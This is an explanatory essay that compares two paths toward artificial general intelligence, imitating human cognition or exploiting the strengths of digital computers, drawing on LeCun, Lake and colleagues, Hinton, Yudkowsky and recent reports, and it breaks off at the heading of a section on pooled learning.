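# Human-style cognition or digital strengths: which is the shorter path to artificial intelligence

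## What the two routes are and what would make one shorter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about how to build one. Some favor the human-cognition route, which reproduces the way people think and learn, at any level from mental abilities down to neurons. Others favor the digital route, which builds on what digital computers do well, such as exact copying and very fast search, whether or not people work that way. Today's leading systems fit neither route neatly. Their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so they reproduce what people say without copying how brains produce it.

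The disagreement affects where research money goes. A funder who thinks the human-cognition route is shorter will pay for cognitive science and small experiments, while one who thinks the opposite will buy data centres, and the money is hard to redirect later. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. It adds that a new approach may show its value only at large scale, and that reaching that scale takes new investment, possibly in chips and software that suit the old approach better. Funders therefore have to choose before most of the evidence is available.

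### How present systems learn

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. *L'apprentissage Profond* (LeCun, 2016), an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, explained the idea with the perceptron, a machine from 1957 that simulates a single neuron. To tell an A from a B, the perceptron multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "A" if the total passes a threshold and "B" otherwise. The weights start at zero. The training rule adds the pixel values to the weights when the machine labels an A as a B, and subtracts them when it labels a B as an A.

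Modern networks stack many layers of such units. Their training procedure, gradient descent, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then adjusts it slightly that way. LeCun compared this to walking downhill in fog to reach a village in a valley.

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. For each word in a passage, a transformer computes how relevant every earlier word is and combines their information in proportion. This lets it connect a pronoun to a name several pages back. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words in a text, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring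 behaviour more likely.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but developers can still improve its answers by using more computation on each question (inference-time compute). For example, they can let the model write out a long chain of reasoning, or have it produce many answers and select one.

### What a machine can copy

Human output is the easiest thing to copy because there is so much of it on the internet. Pretrained language models copy it on a vast scale, which we call output imitation. Mechanism imitation, or copying the process behind the output, is harder, and researchers have tried it at several levels.

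Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked at the level of mental abilities. Their General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, compared its current position with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon wanted the program to reach correct solutions the way people do, so they compared its steps with those of people working on the same problems. The perceptron belongs one level down, with learning algorithms, because its training rule resembles the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal for how connections between neurons strengthen.

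The best-known example of copying the brain's structure is the convolutional network, which LeCun helped to invent. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that detect small local features, and other cells that pool the results across a neighbourhood. Convolutional networks alternate the same two operations. One from Bell Labs read an estimated 10 to 20 percent of all cheques written in the United States in the early 2000s. Whole brain emulation would go furthest in copying the brain, by simulating a scanned one.

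A system can be human-like at one of these levels and alien at another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Their main example is the image classifier, which labels most photographs as a person would. Many classifiers also have the cortex-inspired layout. Yet an attacker can make the program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for anyone to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the image that carry real information but are invisible to people.

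Similar results are therefore poor evidence of similar workings. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) illustrates this with an honest student and a cheat who earn the same grade. Success at one level of imitation is also little evidence about the others. The success of convolutional networks supports borrowing the layout of the visual cortex, but not learning as a child does, because ImageNet, the photograph collection that made them famous, supplied 1.2 million training examples.

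### Four meanings of "shorter"

One route might be shorter than another in calendar years, in computation, in data, or in the number of scientific problems left to solve. A route that is shorter by one of these measures can be longer by another, and this happens even in arithmetic. To multiply 4,738 by 6,251, a person with pencil and paper recalls sixteen single-digit products, carries, and adds up four rows, which takes about a minute. A simple 64-bit circuit in a processor forms 4,096 one-bit products, nearly all of them zero in this case, and sums them in about a billionth of a second.

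Which of the two needs less computation depends on what we count. The person takes fewer written steps, but by LeCun's rough estimate the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, or 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> in that minute, though most of them may have nothing to do with the sum.

The circuit needs no example data, while a child needs the times tables and a good deal of practice. But this is only because the circuit's designers already had an exact rule for multiplying. Nobody has written down such a rule for recognising a face, so an engineer who wants a machine to do that must either solve the scientific problem of finding one or collect data. The quickest way to get sums done in a country without chip factories is to teach a clerk, but where the factories already exist, another million multipliers cost next to nothing.

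In AI, more of one of the four quantities can also make up for less of another, and the rates at which they substitute matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of usable computation into three factors. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these factors increase usable computation roughly tenfold a year, an estimate the researchers consider conservative but very uncertain.

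Suppose the digital route needs a thousand times more computation than the human-cognition route. Growth of tenfold a year would close that gap in three years. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends held, closing it would take a little over four and a half years, and with better hardware alone it would take seventeen. A human-cognition project that needed little computation but ten years of scientific work would finish after the digital route in the first two cases and before it in the last.

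The route that needs the least data can require unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, considers every program that could have generated the observations so far and gives far more weight to the simpler ones. Averaged over all computable sequences, no other learner gets more out of its data, but no computer can run it exactly because that would take endless computation.

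Unsolved problems are the hardest of the four to estimate. In 2016 LeCun guessed that processors were about a million times less powerful than the brain, a gap that Moore's law (the long-running improvement in computer chips) would close around 2045. But he warned against relying on that date, because raw computing power is of little use to people who do not understand the principles of learning.

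### Birds and aeroplanes

Both camps often argue from the history of flight. The best-known version, in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, is that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and took up wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Lake and colleagues (2016) quote it in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They favour reverse-engineering human thought, but call AI that doesn't do this "perfectly reasonable and useful".

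Hayes and Ford developed the comparison with flight most fully in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), which criticizes the test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. They grant that copying birds once made sense. Nobody knew whether feathers, flapping or even the beak kept a bird in the air, and copying everything was a way to find out. In their account, engineers made progress when they set functional goals instead. The Wrights separated power-to-weight ratio, lift, sideways stability, and the control of pitch and yaw, and solved them one at a time by whatever means worked. David Poole and Alan Mackworth draw the same lesson in *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a section of their textbook, but concede that birds still fly much better through forests.

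The history is more complicated than this. *Biological Engineering* (2025) recounts that Leonardo da Vinci noted the importance of a curved wing for lift in a 1505 study of bird flight. Hayes and Ford maintain that the aerofoil came from experiments with artificial flyers and that people recognised it in a gull's wing only later. Both may be right, since people can copy a curve long before they know why it works. Inventors gave up flapping early. George Cayley flew a fixed-wing model glider in 1804, a century before the Wrights.

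The Wright brothers kept watching birds. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of May 1900, Wilbur reported that buzzards seemed to recover their balance after a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers went on to balance their own aircraft by twisting its wings. The AI researcher Dileep George, replying to Lake and colleagues in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017), wrote that even the idea that flight does not require flapping came from seeing eagles soar.

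Early aircraft borrowed wings from nature but did not flap them. LeCun warned against copying nature too closely with the example of Clément Ader, a French engineer who copied the bat, got off the ground in 1890, and is now little known outside France. Ader could not tell which details of a bat mattered for flight and which were accidents of evolution and biochemistry. Aircraft designers eventually learned this from aerodynamics, and LeCun asked what the equivalent would be for intelligence. There is still no agreed answer. The best-developed candidate, the mathematical theory that includes Solomonoff induction, is still far from practical use, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

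For this reason the analogy cannot show which route is shorter. Everyone in the dispute is willing to copy the essential features of human thought and leave out the rest, as aircraft designers kept the wing and left out the feathers. They disagree over which features are essential. Learning from a few examples might be, or having a body, or neither. The answer may also depend on the task. *Biological Engineering* reports that small machines with flapping wings now offer superior precision and energy efficiency, so flapping is useful for some machines, though not for airliners.

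George also jokes about a flight researcher who ignores birds, writes down a mathematical objective for flight, and ends up building a catapult. Aircraft designers could at least tell whether a machine was flying or had just been thrown, but people in AI disagree even about what counts as intelligence.

### What counts as arriving

One possible goal is a machine that can do what people can do, with roughly the same strengths and weaknesses. The Turing test applies this standard to conversation, and it penalises inhuman talents as well as inhuman failings. Hayes and Ford describe a winning program in the Loebner competition, a contest based on the test, that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed.

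Artificial intelligence can also be defined without requiring any resemblance to humans. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version averages an agent's expected performance over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. The score doesn't depend on how the agent achieves its goals or on the resources it uses. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they consider adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". A machine that drew as much power as a city would score the same as a 25-watt brain that performed equally well. Legg and Hutter's measure could therefore be used, in principle, to establish that a route had led to intelligence, but not that it was the shorter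 route.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects their reason for giving simple environments more weight, which is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale can work. They argue that for every formula that combines abilities into one number, there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They expect AI to remain what they call strange intelligence, superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any person would make. On this view, neither one bizarre error nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

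Which route is shorter depends partly on how AGI is defined. A definition that requires a human profile of abilities favours the human-cognition route, because a machine of any other design has to fill every gap in its abilities before it qualifies. A definition based on average performance across a broad range of tasks is more favourable to the digital route, since great strength at some tasks can make up for weakness at others. Genewein and colleagues take a position in between, defining AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that reaches this level to be superhuman at many of them already.

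## The case for copying how people think

Supporters of copying human cognition point out that general intelligence already exists. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn a language, a trade and some mathematics, so at least one design for a general learner works. Engineers who ignore that design have to search among all the programs a computer could run. Nearly all of those programs do nothing useful, and engineers can rarely tell how close a failed one came to working. Copying the brain narrows the search to designs similar to one that already works.

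Comparing machines with people also helps show what the machines lack. If a person learns a game in a quarter of an hour and a machine needs a month, the person has something the machine doesn't, and psychologists can run experiments to find out what it is. Researchers have looked to human thinking since the field began. As *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* recounts, Alan Turing suspected in 1950 that building and educating a child-machine would be easier than capturing an adult mind. In 1974 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, refused to separate theories of human thought from plans for intelligent machines, because neither field had good enough theories on its own.

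But a single example cannot show which of its features matter. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report on an August 2025 workshop on NeuroAI, their term for bringing neuroscience into AI. They describe humans and animals as "proofs by existence" that a body may play a crucial role in general intelligence, and they hypothesise that a generally intelligent machine will need one. Every undisputed example of general intelligence has a body, but it also has cells, a metabolism and a childhood, and the same reasoning would make all of those necessary. To make a stronger case, supporters of copying how people think have to explain which human abilities make general intelligence possible, and why.

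### What people bring to a new task

The best-known attempt to make this case is a paper by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, circulated in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017. They contrast two views of learning. In the first, learning is pattern recognition, which means finding features that go with a label or a reward. In the second, the learner builds a model of what causes the things it sees, and can then use that model to explain, imagine and plan. Lake and his co-authors think human learning is mostly model building, and they use two test problems to show the difference.

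In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player hops between moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo, avoids birds and bears, and must reach the finished igloo before time runs out. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play from the pixels and the score, had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games but did badly at this one. It trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite, compared with roughly two hours for a professional player, and still scored less than a tenth as much. Improved versions reached 83 and then 96 percent of the professional's score, but after two hours of experience the 83 percent version was still playing almost at random. The researchers Ullman and Tenenbaum each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within twenty minutes of practice both had beaten the professional's average.

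Lake and colleagues attribute the gap partly to what they call start-up software, abilities that appear early in childhood, such as intuitive physics. By two months, infants expect objects to persist, to hold together and not to pass through one another. A player who sees objects can cope when a floe changes colour or a bear turns up, but the same change would ruin the DQN's play until somebody retrained it.

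One theory is that people run a rough simulation in their heads, like the physics engine in a video game. Such a simulation predicts quite closely how adults judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, and can handle new questions, such as what would happen if someone glued two blocks together. PhysNet, a neural network from Facebook, matched people at judging photographs of small towers, but it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes and learned only about falling towers.

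Intuitive psychology also develops early. Someone who watches an expert steer around the birds in Frostbite can infer that birds are dangerous without dying. Lake and colleagues favour models in which people assume that others choose efficient means to their ends, then infer goals and beliefs from actions. In their example, one character blocks another's way to a box. This looks like hindering, but it is protection if the box contains something harmful that the other doesn't know about, and paternalism if the other knows and wants it anyway. A learner that relied on surface cues would need a new exception for each case.

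The remaining ingredients concern how people learn, and the paper's other test problem, the Characters Challenge, illustrates them best. A standard collection of handwritten digits supplies 6,000 training examples of each digit, and by 2012 the best networks misread only 0.2 percent of new ones. A person can learn an unfamiliar letter from a single example, and can also draw new versions of it, divide it into strokes, and invent other letters that suit the same alphabet.

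Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had built a program, Bayesian Program Learning, that could do much of this. It represents each letter as a small procedure for drawing it. The procedure combines simple pen movements into strokes and joins the strokes by relations such as "starts at the end of", an example of compositionality, the building of new ideas from reusable parts. The procedure is also causal, because its steps resemble those of a person writing. The program learns to learn by using its experience with earlier alphabets to predict which strokes and relations a new one will contain. Given one example of a letter, it searches for the procedures most likely to have produced it, then runs them again to draw more. It matched people at recognising new letters from one example and outperformed the convolutional networks of the time.

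These comparisons describe the machines of 2016. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, including Frostbite, but it took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play. A year later EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, played 26 games for two hours each and achieved a median score above the human level. That is good evidence for model building, although EfficientZero has no start-up software and remained far below the human score at Frostbite. Neural networks also became much better at recognising new letters, but in a 2019 review Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum found less progress on drawing and inventing them.

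Language models have changed this debate more. Lake and his co-authors listed eleven new goals that a person could adopt in Frostbite without retraining, such as beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. A user can give a current language model a new goal in one sentence. The model can also explain, from a written description, why blocking somebody's way to a dangerous box might be kind, even though its developers never programmed a theory of other minds into it.

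This is consistent with the paper, which leaves open whether children are born with these ingredients or acquire them, and whether engineers should build them in. But it weakens the case for copying human cognition. If a general learner can pick up the ingredients from enough data, engineers don't first have to discover how people represent them. The 2016 argument then rests mainly on how quickly people learn, since they still need far less data.

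### Predicting states instead of pixels

Lake and his co-authors asked whether a network could learn physics in general from the kind of raw input that a child receives. Yann LeCun is trying to build such a network. He left Meta in 2025, having argued that larger language models alone would not reach human level. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes his proposed alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

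A system that predicts every pixel of the next video frame must guess the position of each leaf on a windy day, which is impossible and hardly matters to someone crossing the road. JEPA predicts a summary instead. In the video version, V-JEPA, training hides parts of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers that describe their content. A second network, the predictor, uses these to guess the numbers the encoder would produce for the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference between the guessed and actual numbers, so the system gains nothing by keeping details it cannot predict.

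The system could predict perfectly without learning anything if the encoder gave the same numbers for every clip. To prevent this, V-JEPA takes the target numbers from a second copy of the encoder, which changes only slowly and which the training error cannot adjust directly.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, reports results for the larger V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The model correctly identified the action in 77.3 percent of clips from Something-Something v2, a dataset in which the movement matters more than the objects. On Epic-Kitchens-100, a set of first-person cooking videos, the task is to predict the next action, and the correct answer was among the model's top five predictions about 40 percent of the time.

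Watching video does not teach a system what its own actions will do, so the researchers trained another predictor on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, together with data on the arm's movements. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how the resulting system plans from pictures of subgoals that people give it. The system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose result is closest to the picture, carries out the first movement, and then plans again. With no reward and no training on the particular task, it could pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent with unfamiliar objects.

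Sixty-two hours is very little robot experience, which supports LeCun's claim that most knowledge of the physical world can come from watching. But those hours followed training on more than a century of video, far more than a child sees. The tasks were also short, and people had already broken them into subgoals.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to build models of cause and effect that would do this work themselves, including outside the physical world. A manager who decides to enter a new market, for example, breaks the decision into steps and then into smaller steps. According to Transformer, supporters of world models suspect that language models are unreliable at long tasks because they lack a good enough model of cause and effect. Being able to move a cup is still far from being able to plan a market entry, and the article also acknowledges little hard evidence that scaling up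 language models is about to stop working.

### Innate rewards for a general learner

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the non-profit Convergent Research, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, look to the brain's learning objectives to explain its abilities. In 2016 Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that different brain areas optimise different objectives, and that these objectives change as a child develops. Language models are pretrained on one simple objective, predicting the next word, whereas much of what evolution built into the brain may be a much richer set of objectives.

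Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger, which includes the cortex, is a general learner that starts life knowing almost nothing about the world. The other, which he calls the steering subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It produces innate drives, reflexes and rewards, which set the learner's goals.

The steering subsystem is limited because genes cannot refer to ideas a person has yet to learn. They can wire the brainstem to react to something small that scuttles, but not to the word "spider". The proposed solution is that part of the learner practises predicting the brainstem's reactions. Once it has learned that spiders cause a flinch, hearing that there is a spider on one's back is enough to cause a flinch too. In this way a crude innate signal can become attached to sophisticated ideas. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts, such as the wish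 for approval, develop similarly.

Some findings fit this account. Newborns a few minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face, which would direct a general learner towards people from the start. The brain's dopamine system also appears to use temporal difference learning, in which a learner predicts its future reward, predicts again a moment later, and corrects the first prediction towards the second. As Transformer points out, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described this method mathematically in the 1980s, years before anyone found it in the brain. So engineers can discover a principle the brain uses without copying the brain. If Marblestone and Byrnes are right, engineers already have something like the brain's learning algorithm but are missing its rewards.

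In a related proposal, Fellous and colleagues suggest giving machines a sense of pain and pleasure as a basis for artificial emotions, and signals like those of dopamine or serotonin to control when and what a system learns.

This programme has produced the least of the current ones. Neither Marblestone nor Byrnes has used the account to build a machine that others could test, and nobody has a full list of the innate rewards, especially the social ones. On this account, the missing piece may be small compared with the whole brain, but finding it is a scientific problem that more computing power will not necessarily solve.

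### A planner modelled on the hippocampus

Wolfgang Maass and Yukun Yang, of Graz University of Technology, have a working program for a narrower ability, planning. The university's announcement on AlphaGalileo, *Brain-inspired AI developed by TU Graz is capable of flexible planning*, lists the three mechanisms they took from brain research. Cognitive maps turn relations between things into distances and directions. Random variation produces alternative plans, and compositional coding builds situations from reusable parts.

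Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, each fire when the animal is in a particular place. Before the rat sets off for home, these cells also fire in sequences that trace possible routes there. The routes vary each time and bend around any barrier experimenters add. In *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to build a network that generates possible routes in the same way.

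Their planner represents each situation as a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. As it explores, it predicts the next point and corrects its errors, and so learns how far and in which direction each action moves the point. It also learns the reverse, a table of weights *W* that converts a difference between two points into the actions that would cause it.

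The planner subtracts its current point *s* from the goal *s\** and computes *W*(*s\** − *s*). This gives every action a score, which is higher the more directly the action leads towards the goal. The planner adds random noise to the scores, rules out impossible actions and chooses the best of the rest. It simulates taking that action by adding the action's effect to *s*, then repeats the calculation from the new point. Although *W* learned only from single steps, it also works for distant goals, because the map is close to linear and a hundred steps north lie in the same direction as one. When the goal changes, the planner only has to replace *s\**.

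Lin and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In a simulated square arena, the planner imagined routes through a quarter of the arena it had never visited, and steered around obstacles. The second problem was to find short paths through random networks of 32 to 160 points. Three standard search algorithms always found the five shortest paths. The planner's paths were slightly longer in the larger networks, but it examined far fewer points before finding its first path.

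The hardest test was a puzzle in which the solver must work out how a black silhouette divides into blocks. Every known method that can solve all such puzzles needs computation that grows exponentially with the size of the shape. The planner trained on 18,000 five-block silhouettes and was then tested on 2,000 eight-block ones. It solved nearly all of them within a few attempts. With fewer than 20 attempts allowed, it did substantially better than a deep reinforcement learner and a conventional planning method.

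The silhouette result depends partly on help from the designers. At each step, the program receives a list of the blocks that fit, as do its two main rivals. Its designers also gave it a rule that favours removing blocks that stick out, since there are fewer ways to fit those. They report that giving extra weight to the parts that stick out substantially improves performance. In this task, *W* effectively learns to count the pixels that each block would cover. The result therefore shows that the ideas combine well more than it shows that a machine discovered how to solve puzzles.

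The planner has other limits. A U-shaped obstacle can trap it unless its designers turn up the noise, which may make it less stable. Slower methods that examine whole plans can handle harder problems. The design should suit low-power chips modelled on neurons, but nobody has published a power measurement for the program, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers*. The 20 watts that inspired the design is the brain's consumption. Maass calls the work "relatively early stage".

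### Choosing what to copy

The main objection is that someone who copies the brain without understanding it will copy its accidental features along with its useful ones, as Clément Ader did with his bat-shaped aircraft. The brain had to evolve from slow, unreliable cells, fit inside a skull and run on a limited supply of food. Some of its features may solve general problems well, while others may only compensate for those limits. A feature that helps an animal can also be useless to a machine, and Fellous and colleagues warn that a neural design suited to an animal's body may work badly in a robot with a different one.

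The brain is so complicated that it can appear to support almost any theory. Brad Aimone, who works on brain-inspired computing at Sandia National Laboratories, complains in a statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that people have long taken "toy ideas" about cognition and found some justification for them in neuroscience. Aimone expects this to become harder, because researchers can now use wiring diagrams of whole brains and better recordings of neural activity to prove some of those ideas wrong.

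The NeuroAI researchers answer the objection by proposing to copy the brain's principles and leave out the details. Fellous and colleagues want anyone who borrows a brain structure to start with a specific hypothesis about what it does and why that helps. One of their examples is the reflex that keeps vision steady when the head turns. New glasses change how far the eyes must move. The cerebellum detects the resulting blur and slowly corrects the reflex. The brainstem then learns the new setting and can later switch to it almost at once. An engineer can apply this principle of slow adaptation followed by fast switching to a robot without copying the cerebellum.

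In *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) similarly argue that brain-inspired AI has mostly copied structure, such as layers of artificial neurons, and should copy functions such as working memory, mental simulation and the monitoring of one's own reasoning. However, their framework is a conceptual design that doesn't explain how to build these functions.

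Copying principles answers the charge of blind imitation well, but it gives up part of the existence proof's appeal, which was that a working example might save engineers from having to understand intelligence first. If they must know what a structure is for before they borrow it, they still have to do much of that scientific work. The planner from Graz shows that the work is possible for one ability at a time, with a person deciding what to keep and adding whatever brain research does not supply.

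The workshop's participants acknowledged that their field lacked theorems and guarantees and had too few visible success stories. They also complained that AI companies would rather invest in existing methods than explore alternatives. The lack of investment and the lack of successes make each other worse, because researchers who cannot afford large experiments have few chances to produce a success that would attract money.

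## The case for building on what digital computers do well

Supporters of the digital route argue that engineers should look for a kind of intelligence that suits digital computers, and need not wait for science to explain how evolution produced intelligence from cells. They point to digital affordances, which are things that digital hardware or software makes possible and a brain cannot do. For example, a chip carries out billions of steps in the time a neuron takes to fire a few hundred times, and anyone can copy a file exactly.

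Listing the strengths of digital computers is easier than showing that they shorten the path to general intelligence. A faster processor might help engineers build a generally intelligent machine sooner, or it might only speed up the machine once it exists. In the second case, the processor increases what the finished system could do but gives a funder no reason to prefer one way of building it.

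### Three lists of advantages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, drew up one of the first careful lists of computers' strengths in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). The list began with what ordinary programs already did better than people, such as repeating a task without getting bored, keeping their place in a long calculation, and running through simple steps much faster than neurons can. But he warned that an intelligent machine would not necessarily inherit these strengths, because it would not itself be a computer program, just as a person is not a cell. Language models later proved him right. They run on chips that multiply flawlessly, yet for years they got long multiplications wrong unless they wrote out the steps or used a calculator.

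Yudkowsky's longer list covers abilities that human minds lack but other minds might have. A mind could have a sense for program code, as people have a sense for shapes. It could inspect and edit its own thought processes, or absorb new hardware. He calculated that the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, grew sixfold in human ancestors over five million years, after adjusting for body and brain size. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

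This part of the paper assumes that someone has already built a general intelligence. Yudkowsky spent most of the rest on the many cooperating parts such a system would need. He used human psychology as his guide to them, though he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted the advantages into better hardware, self-improvement, cooperation between copies, and freedom from human biases. He too started from a digital mind that already exists, and he defined a hardware advantage as whatever that mind has beyond the processing power and memory of a human brain. His digital minds also include uploads, which are human minds running as software. This is a problem for the digital route, because if any mind on a computer can be copied, paused and sped up, then engineers who succeeded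 in reproducing human cognition would get the same benefits.

The most recent list of digital advantages, by Genewein and colleagues, has six entries: input and output speed, internal processing speed, memory, the ability to move between machines, exact copying, and shared experience. They chose advantages that grow as computers become more powerful. Because they are writing about what happens after AGI, their list describes a machine that already exists. To use it in an argument about the shorter path, one has to show that engineers can exploit the same advantages while they are still building AGI.

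### Speed and memory

Fast input is an advantage for those who build on digital strengths. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and pretraining at its current scale depends on that speed. Developers now pretrain a large model on roughly ten trillion words, which would take a person more than 200,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Fast input helps less when the information has to come from the physical world, because a faster computer doesn't make a cup fall or a cell culture grow any faster.

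Processing speed benefits both the finished system and its builders. Yudkowsky estimates that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a one-second thought can have only about 200 sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. Sotala points out that a mind 10 percent faster than an equally skilled rival would gain more than a month every year. Speed also shortens the builders' experiments. DeepMind's Agent57 would have needed 42 years to learn its Atari games at normal speed, longer than any research group could have waited.

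Much of the recent growth in computing, however, comes from using more processors at once, which does not speed up every task. By Amdahl's law, if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of the work, they finish the whole task 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one processor. When they can share 95 percent of the work, a thousand processors are slightly less than 20 times as fast as one, and adding more cannot raise the speedup above 20. Sotala adds the usual reply, by the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. AI developers did this when they trained larger networks on more data.

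Whether memory shortens the path is harder to judge. Genewein and colleagues note that current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and that a machine's working memory can be far larger than a person's. A system with this much memory becomes useful early because it can answer many questions by recalling something similar. But that also makes it hard for developers to tell whether the system can deal with anything new, so they may think they are closer to general intelligence than they are.

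### Moving and copying

A program can move to another computer, perhaps even while it is running. A finished AI can therefore get regular upgrades and outlast any one machine. Its builders also need to be able to move it during training, because hardware fails. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers would never have finished if they had needed to start over each time, but they could go back to a recently saved copy of the weights.

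Exact copying has attracted the most attention for its economic effects. Sotala observes that a child takes nine months to be born and two or three decades to become a productive worker, while a copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware it runs on. The copy also has everything the original has learned. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems could train one specialist, run many copies while there is demand, and later halt them without permanent loss.

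These strengths multiply an intelligence that already exists. If a machine lacks some ingredient of general intelligence, a million copies of it lack the same ingredient. Yudkowsky similarly writes that six people have an advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

Copying is more useful for reaching general intelligence as a research tool. An AI laboratory can start a thousand experiments from the same weights, change one thing in each, and keep whichever version does best, whereas a psychologist can't teach the same child to read twice by different methods and compare the results. Sotala describes a digital mind that improves itself by testing altered copies and deleting the failures, but human developers can do the same long before any machine can. They still have to think of changes worth testing and find a reliable way to measure improvement.

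### Hinton's two paths

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known argument that digital hardware helps with learning itself. In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalled that he had always expected AI to become smarter as it became more like the brain. He told a panel at CBMM, an MIT centre that studies natural and artificial intelligence, that he began to doubt this while thinking about how analogue computers could save energy.

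Hinton presented the argument in a May 2023 lecture in Cambridge, "Two Paths to Intelligence". His summary, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), begins with the original purpose of digital computers, which was to let people tell them exactly what to do. This requires every chip of a given design to give the same results. Manufacturers achieve this with precise fabrication and a lot of electrical power, so the same program can run on any of the chips.

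A machine that learns what to do might not need such uniformity. It could use analogue circuits, which represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages. When a voltage drives a current through a component, the current equals the voltage multiplied by the component's conductance, so the conductance can serve as a weight. Currents that flow into the same wire add up. The circuit can therefore do the multiplication and addition that make up most of a neural network's computation, using much less energy than a digital chip would.

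The drawback is that no two analogue circuits are quite alike. Training would fit the weights to the quirks of one piece of hardware, and the same weights would give different results on another. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. It could be passed on only by training another machine to imitate the first one's outputs. He describes this process as slow and painful, and people have the same difficulty passing on what they know.

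Mortal machines are also harder to train. Digital networks use backpropagation for gradient descent, sending the error backwards through the network to find the right direction for every weight at once. This requires an accurate description of what the network did, which nobody has for a circuit full of quirks. Engineers could instead change one weight slightly, check whether the answers improve, and go on to the next weight. But Hinton told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that backpropagation would be a billion times faster than this in a network with a billion connections. Better methods exist for analogue hardware, but Hinton thinks backpropagation scales up much better than any of them.

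Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. This bears on how to build AI as well as how capable it can become, since engineers rely on backpropagation from the first day of training. But Hinton also told Mounk that AI succeeded when researchers took their inspiration from biology instead of logic. He favours a network loosely modelled on the brain and trained by backpropagation, which the brain may be unable to use.

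### How copies pool what they learn

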